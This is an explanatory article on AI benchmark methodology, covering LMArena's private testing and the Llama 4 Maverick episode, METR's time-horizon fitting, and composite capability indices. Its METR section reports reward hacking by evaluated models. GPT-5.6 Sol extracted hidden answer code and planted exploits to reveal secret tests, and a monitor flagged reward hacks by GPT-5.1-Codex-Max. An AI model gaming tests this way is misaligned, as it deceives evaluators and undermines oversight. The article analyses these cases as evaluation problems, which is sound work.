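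New votes gradually shrink the part of a score that is due to luck. If LMArena pools votes from before and after release, a 20-point excess from the first 1,200 votes falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800. The excess is largest in the days after a launch, when the press is most likely to report the score.

Real versions of a model differ, so testing many also finds some that voters do prefer. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, and the measurement error is still 10. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points would reflect a real difference in popularity that would persist with new votes, and the other 9 would be luck.

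### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the claim that private testing could raise a score by more than 100 points. It said that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived.

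Singh and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, which treats identical and differing versions separately. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, they calculate an excess of 17.7 points. Their approximation runs high for this few versions, and the exact figure under their assumptions is about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. But they consider differing versions more realistic, and their simulation of these gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. A summary box in the revised paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, which is inconsistent with that result.

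LMArena was right that the 100-point figure had little support. The 50-point figure also depends on an assumed spread, and only LMArena and the companies have the private scores needed to test it. The remaining disagreement is about what the score should measure. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, while LMArena says any lasting gain must come from a better model. According to The Decoder, LMArena described helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" as positive.

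The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, whose licences are more restrictive than those of fully open-source models. The revised paper gives 8.9% for open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

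LMArena also denied that its policy on private testing was secret. Willison (2024) had quoted a public passage that allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously, but it did not mention testing several versions at once. LMArena did not promise to make this explicit until after the criticism.

Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome through their connection to Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. LMArena pointed out that Cohere had tested nine models before release since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that they entered private versions on the main leaderboard as part of their experiments, and that Cohere had never tested any there before. Their connection to Cohere is a good reason to check their work,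 but it does not change the statistical effect of choosing the best of many scores.

### Data and removals

Companies also get data from LMArena. A company that runs its own model receives every question visitors ask it, while a company whose model runs on another firm's servers could request only 20% of that model's conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also says its calculation corrects the ratings for this, but the correction does not address the extra data that the companies behind those models receive.

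To test how much LMArena data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, in which another AI model judges answers to 500 questions taken from LMArena. The version trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of comparisons, compared with 42.7% for the version trained on 30% LMArena data and 49.9% for the version trained on 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% without LMArena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the training seems to have taught the model mainly what LMArena's visitors ask and like.

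LMArena replied that ArenaHard involves no human voters, so the experiment is no evidence of gains on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate very closely with LMArena's. That correlation makes some advantage plausible, but a model trained on this kind of question might score better with an AI judge than with people. The size of the advantage is uncertain without a test on the live site.

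The researchers' last main complaint is that LMArena stops showing some models. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in ten or fewer votes on average, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

Removing models can still distort ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. Visitors' questions changed considerably, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired before this rise would have had little chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation doesn't show how much removals distorted LMArena's ranking.

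### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta had already placed near the top of LMArena by adapting a model to its voters. When it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for a model called Maverick. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some later accounts say it came first.

The score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", not the Maverick that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the ordinary Maverick to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that the ordinary version was in 32nd place by 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark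 rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Luck in choosing among 27 versions probably explains little of a 30-place drop. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, the two finished 38 points and nine places apart. Places are not evenly spaced, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the two Mavericks differed by much more than 20 points. Most of the difference presumably came from Meta's customisation.

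### Rules since 2025

LMArena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. This corrects for most of the luck involved in picking the highest scorer from many models, provided readers notice the label.

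Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. A company that wants a model ranked on LMArena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and LMArena removes the model if they differ. This rule appears in the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. That version also let companies choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, for tests of public models. The October version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

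LMArena has not adopted the recommendation that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, to publish the score of every version it tests. They also wanted a fixed limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Under the October 2026 policy, companies may still test several versions and withdraw any of them, and LMArena still shares the results with them privately. Willison asked for a footnote on each leading model giving the number of versions tested and their scores. The policy does not require one, so outsiders still cannot tell how many versions a company chose from.

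A company's influence over its ranking matters more now that LMArena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Outsiders can use LMArena's open-source method to check how it calculated a rating, but not how many private tests came before that rating.

A company could also try to rig the votes. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that users can work out which anonymous model wrote an answer and vote accordingly, at low cost. They did not investigate whether anyone had done so. LMArena limits votes from each internet address, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

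### Style and correctness

Voters can usually see how clear and friendly an answer is, but they may not know whether it is right. According to Willison, answers that use bulleted lists or are a particular length tend to do better. LMArena's Style Control setting tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

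Presentation therefore helped Maverick, but fifth place is still far above 32nd. Either the experimental version also gave better answers, or it pleased voters in ways that Style Control does not measure, perhaps through its tone or confidence. A statistical adjustment can account only for the features included in it. It can also overcorrect, since a long answer may be better because it explains more.

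LMArena has found other influences on votes that have nothing to do with quality. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary conversations into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. LMArena now corrects for both.

None of this shows that voters prefer wrong answers to right ones. When one model makes an obvious mistake, the better model should win. Style matters most when both answers are correct or when the voter can't tell which one is, and this probably happens more often as models improve. LMArena's Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, uses only the most demanding 5.5% of questions. These are more likely to reveal differences between strong models, but the rankings still depend on voters' opinions of the answers.

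### What a forecaster can learn

LMArena's ratings are relative. A rating of 1500 does not correspond to any particular task, and if every model gained 100 points, the predicted results would stay the same. If the best model each year led the previous year's best by 100 points, voters would prefer the new model 64% of the time. That would be steady progress in that sense, but it would not show whether any of the models could do a programmer's job.

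The ratings may also not reflect changes in what people expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* considers whether voters' standards rise over time. If voters became stricter with all models equally, they might choose "both are bad" more often, but the difference between two models' ratings need not change.

Luck in private testing probably has little effect on the long-run trend. With a standard error of 10 points, testing 100 identical versions instead of 27 would raise the best score by only about 5 points on average, and new votes would remove even that gain. Adapting models to voters' tastes could have a larger and more lasting effect. If companies got better at this every year, ratings would rise without a matching improvement in the models' ability to do useful work.

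The leaderboard is more informative about competition. It can show roughly how long open-weight models take to match the best proprietary ones in voter preference, which matters to a forecaster who expects rivalry to speed up progress. Maverick's two ranks are still a reason to compare released versions after many new votes and to ignore differences of a few places.

LMArena has begun to measure more than preferences. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to correct the model. These signs are closer to evidence of success than preferences are, though a user may download a file that turns out to be useless. LMArena is also still changing the scoring. Until October 2026, one measure was based only on how quickly a model recovered from failed computer commands, so a model that never made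 a mistake got no credit. When LMArena changed the formula, many models moved in that ranking although the models themselves had not changed.

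## How does METR compute a time horizon, and how much depends on its choices?

Unlike LMArena's relative ratings, METR's time horizon has a unit that people outside the field can understand, the working time of a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to compare AI systems with people. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, not the model's. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

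### From test runs to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took during quality checks.

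Each model attempts every task six times, although Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), gives eight as the typical number. Reviewers change any pass that came from reward hacking into a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the success rate falls as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes humans time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

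On the original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.42 doublings. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so *b* is ln(4)/3.42, or about 0.41. Each halving of a task's length therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by about 1.5. A two-hour task is 1.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives a 63% chance of success. The curve predicts 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks, so the success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer.

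These percentages are averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed in every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeating the fit many times on random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On the larger suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

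### How METR's choices move the figure

METR has published several alternative results for three recent models, which show how much a time horizon depends on decisions made after the test runs.

| Model | Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| | Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| | Count reward hacks as successes | 3 h 50 min |
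| | Do both | About 5 h 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before the March 2026 correction | About 14.5 h |
| | After the correction | 12 h |
| | Treat every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 h |
| | Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as failure (standard) | 11.3 h |
| | Discard runs with cheating | 71 h |
| | Count cheating as success | Over 270 h |

The seven faulty tasks were ambiguous or required tools that the model did not have. METR found them by reading failed runs of an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because reading failed runs would not reveal a faulty task that let a model pass too easily. Leaving out the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

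The March 2026 correction fixed a mistake in METR's fitting program. The program had included regularisation, a penalty on extreme values that statisticians often use to stop a fit from following noise too closely. Here it penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out flatter than the data warranted. For the strongest models, the flatter curve fell to 50% at a longer task length, which raised the horizon by up to 20%. The penalty tended to shorten the horizon for weak models, so it also slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak to strong models.

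Barry found that a few failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost zero probability, so the program has to flatten the whole curve to fit them. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The drop in the 50% horizon, the headline figure, is clearly an artefact of the method, because the change only improved the model's results.

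Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. He also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

A handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so laboratories could train on them. Excluding these tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10% but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a public set of AI research problems. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple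 checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so a real gain in ability seems the more likely explanation.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The correction for reward hacking used to be small. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed reward hacking in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures shortened the time horizon by more than an hour but did not affect METR's conclusions about risk.

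In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR's standard method gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated raises the estimate to 71 hours and the top of the interval to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. It also leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

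METR considers none of the three figures robust, and none of them shows how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which is what a forecaster would want to know. Counting a run with cheating as a success is plainly too generous, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. New runs in which the model cheated less would help more than rescoring the old ones, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

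### The 16-hour ceiling

The fitted curve can give a horizon far longer than any task in the suite. METR warns about horizons above 16 hours because the suite has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. If success fell with task length as slowly as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks. METR would then have to estimate where success crosses 50% with little data from below that point.

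METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other 26. Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A task that METR lists as 16 hours might really take four.

The problem was visible before any model reached the ceiling. In late 2025 METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model's result on each task. It was only about 10 hours on the original suite, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks, even though choosing the best result after the fact includes lucky successes and so inflates the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

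On 20 November 2026, METR published results from newer and much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That would put the measurements well above the old ceiling. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimated, so the new figures may still depend on guesses about how long people would need. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

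### What this does to a forecast

METR's January 2026 release gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The dates below show when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, if it grew at each of these rates from Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
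|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 h (before the correction) | December 2026 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 12 h (after the correction) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | March 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |

Each halving of the starting horizon delays the forecast date by one doubling time, whatever the target. The correction reported in March moves the date by less than a month at the fastest doubling rate and by less than two months at the slowest. Using only private tasks cuts the horizon by 40%, but even that moves the date less than the choice of doubling time, which moves it by more than a year.

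This is why Kwa defends the slope of the trend much more firmly than any single model's horizon. He considers the original work's most important results to be the doubling of the horizon every six to seven months since 2019 and the resulting prediction of a one-month horizon in 2030. But recent models are so far above that trend line that extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6, even at the slow long-run pace, gives a one-month horizon in early 2028.

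The slope depends on METR's choices too, though less than the horizons do. When METR replaced the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were largely the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, and the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the software that runs the tests made much less difference.

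The starting point for a forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain by a factor of 24. If time horizons double every 89 days, starting from METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours in June 2026 gives a one-month horizon in June 2027, while starting from 71 hours gives one in October 2026. If cheating counts as success, the model's horizon was already longer than a month when METR tested it. A forecaster would do better to leave the model out than to pick one of these estimates.

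If Faisal reports them correctly, the November figures fall between METR's fast and slow trends. A 40-hour horizon at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 would reach 167 hours around April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. But the newer tasks differ from the old ones, which may explain part of any jump between the two sets of results.

### Human times

Critics have long doubted METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR's contractors are new to each task, so they need longer than someone who already knows the codebase, and engineers at the leading laboratories would be faster still. Both points suggest that the horizons are too long. Kwa accepts this but notes that METR also excludes people who failed to finish. An attempt abandoned after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that, so counting such attempts would raise both the estimated task times and the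 horizons. Using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise the average times by about 25%.

Random errors in the human times probably stretch the top of METR's scale, because the tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have been overestimated. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. He is very unsure of the result and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

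The human testers' motivation may matter as well. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which a model stops matching METR's testers. On the existing human results, Claude roughly matches them at every length, which is why the number in the title is so large. If better-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure would drop to 35.9 minutes. But the estimated date for models reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026, because rapid growth quickly makes up for even a very large difference in horizon.

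Kwa's main reply relies on the same property. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in human times have little effect on the long-run slope. The reply is convincing for the trend since 2019 but, as his colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out, less so for the trend since 2024, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. For example, if METR saw eight doublings in two years, or one every 91 days, but had listed the long tasks at twice their true length, there would really have been only seven doublings, or one every 104 days.

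A related complaint is that the suite has too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. With so few, a model whose true success rate is 50% could easily score 37% or 63% by chance. On a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, an error of that size changes the estimated horizon by more than a factor of two. METR's fit is more precise than this because it also uses tasks outside that range, but its error bars are still about a factor of two each way.

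METR does not really dispute the criticism. In reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Kwa, who helped develop the method, said that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because writing tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive. He thought the original suite was large enough for its purpose, but by January 2026 he was increasingly worried that it no longer was.

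### Tidy tasks and software

METR's tasks are tidier than most real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the chart does not show this. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because its tasks resemble work given to a newcomer or a freelancer.

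Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from METR's own research. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, which found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the benchmark's tests.

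Naam argues that the gap is far larger than METR's caveats suggest. He puts the 80% horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates on METR's scale. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any forecast by about five doublings, or some 15 months at 89 days per doubling, without changing the slope. But Naam also says the gap is growing. If he is right, METR's trend overstates both the length of time horizons on real research and how fast they are growing, so applying a fixed discount would not correct it.

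Kwa explains that better tasks are hard to make because laboratories can train their models on any task with automatic scoring, and already do a great deal of this training. To avoid overestimating how models perform in real work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the laboratories' own training environments. Its November update moves away from automatic scoring for some tasks, including one in which models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

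The focus on software is easier to allow for. METR tested other fields and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons were at very different levels. Kwa says the horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but the horizons for visual computer use are not. A forecaster interested in automated programming can therefore use METR's chart fairly directly, while one interested in the whole economy needs separate evidence for most other kinds of work. Even within software, task length does not always predict difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance coding jobs and its models' success at them, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

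### The 50% bar

METR defends its 50% success threshold as the easiest to measure. Kwa acknowledges that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, particularly when mistakes do serious harm or are hard to spot. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would have to report its 99% horizon as zero.

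METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it computes from the same two numbers, *h* and *b*. A model that improves only on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter. Kwa calls the figure "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer that anyone with enough tasks fit a more flexible curve.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, claims that METR's figures overstate ability at 80% success about tenfold because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry's alternative curves instead raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. The two analyses make different assumptions about difficulty. Barry had not yet explored more complex statistical models that allow for this variation, though he thought them unlikely to take the results outside METR's confidence intervals. Until someone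 resolves the disagreement, the 80% horizon is a weak basis for a forecast, even though it sounds like the more cautious choice.

The same reanalysis fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that all four fit equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, or between July 2028 and March 2032 if it is faster than exponential. METR replies that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That test could not include models released after March 2025, and the apparent acceleration has been strongest since then.

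### Doubts about METR itself

Most of these problems would affect any honest evaluator. Another team with METR's budget would also have few long tasks and noisy measurements of how long tasks take humans, and it would have to choose a curve to fit. Even a reader who fully trusts METR should accept its wide error bars and discount the horizons when applying them to real work.

METR's staff decide which suspicious runs are cheating, which tasks are faulty and how long most of the longest tasks would take a person. Outsiders cannot easily check these judgments, so they have to trust METR. About 85% of the tasks are private to guard against contamination, so critics can't read them to see whether the instructions are fair. However, the public horizons depend less on laboratories' permission than METR's redacted report on Anthropic does.

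METR's record gives some reassurance. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, and the forum critiques relied on data it had released. METR publicly corrected the regularisation mistake, which had made recent progress look faster. Within three weeks, Barry had published a list of other reasonable choices, most of which would lower recent 50% horizons further. METR would have had little reason to do this if it were trying to exaggerate AI progress.

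The choice of tasks leaves more room for suspicion. METR admits that it had no strict rule for choosing the tasks it added in January 2026, and the new suite made progress look faster. The added tasks had passed METR's quality checks, and nothing suggests that its staff picked them for their effect on the trend. If METR published its selection rules before testing any models, readers could check how it chose the tasks instead of taking its word.

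## What do the composite indices of Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis measure?

METR's time horizon comes from a single set of tasks, most of them in software. A composite index combines several tests, so one faulty test distorts the score less. Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models released years apart, while Artificial Analysis designed its Intelligence Index mainly to compare the models people can use now.

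### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, and two models have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model *m* a capability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the model's score as

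score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is the same kind of curve that LMArena uses for its ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because the results of models tested on several benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder.

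Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the values for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 60%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 70%. Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α, where *p* is the score:

- Model A: 145.4 + 0.405/0.08 = 150.5
- Model B: 145.4 + 0.847/0.21 = 149.4

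Model A's estimated capability is slightly higher than Model B's despite its lower percentage score, but the estimate for A is less certain. If both scores were five percentage points too high, the ECI would overstate A's capability by about 2.6 points and B's by 1.1. In practice, the ECI requires at least four usable scores per model.

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

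### The trend and its revisions

Epoch AI calculates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year over the same period. If the trend for the highest score is measured from April 2024 instead, the rise is about 15 points a year.

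Ho and colleagues found that progress since April 2024 had been 1.95 times as fast as before. Their evidence for this acceleration is fairly weak, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated data sets that contained none. Their estimate of the overall rate is more reliable. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, 95% of the estimates were within about 20% of the original.

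Because the ECI fits all its estimates jointly, new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. One can estimate the size of these revisions by converting the capability estimates in the 2025 paper to the current scale, using the same two reference models.

| Model | 2025 paper, converted | Later ECI, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0) |
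| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |

Between the two estimates, Epoch AI added benchmarks and changed its statistical method. The gap between o1-mini and o1 doubled from about 3 points to 6, which matters to anyone studying that advance but has little effect on the long-run trend. Lowering the starting point by 1.7 points adds less than one point a year to a slope measured over two years.

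### From points to a date

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that ECI values are meaningful only relative to one another. For example, a gain of 14 points is 70% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A forecaster can also use the scale to estimate when a model will reach a given benchmark score. A model would need an ECI of about 173 to score 90% on WeirdML. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 161 in July 2026, so at 14 points a year, reaching 173 would take about ten months.

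However, no ECI value corresponds to an Automated Coder, so a forecaster who wants to predict when one will arrive has to convert the index into another measure, usually METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain matched roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months.

Ho and colleagues used a similar conversion to project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They seem to count a week as 168 hours. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for the capability they project, which is 11 weeks around the clock but 48 weeks of full-time work. Reading the 17 weeks as working time would therefore greatly underestimate the projected horizon.

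The conversion cannot provide an independent check on METR because METR's data established the relationship. METR's time horizons are also one of the benchmarks in the ECI. A forecaster who treats the ECI and METR's chart as two separate signs that horizons double about every four months is counting some of the same evidence twice.

### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

The Intelligence Index is much simpler. Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests, converts each result to a common scale and takes a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026. The tests fall into four categories, each weighted 25%.

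| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| | GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 3 |
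| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts and false answers) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) gives category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Their average, 26.05, is close to the official total of 26.0. A model with a very different mix of strengths could get the same total.

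Repeated attempts reduce the random variation from a single run, but not the error from using a small number of tasks. By a rough calculation that leaves out AA-Briefcase, the choice of tasks alone could add a standard error of around 1.5 points to the total score of a model that passes about half the tasks in each benchmark. The error in a comparison is usually smaller because all models are tested on the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence of greater general ability.

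The amount of computation matters more. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its maximum effort setting than at its lowest, at about ten times the cost per task, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Artificial Analysis lists the settings separately, while the ECI takes each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the setting. The ECI's method better indicates the upper limit of a model's ability, but it may combine results that no single setting achieves. It also slightly favours models that have had more tries, as with private versions on LMArena.

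### Changes of version

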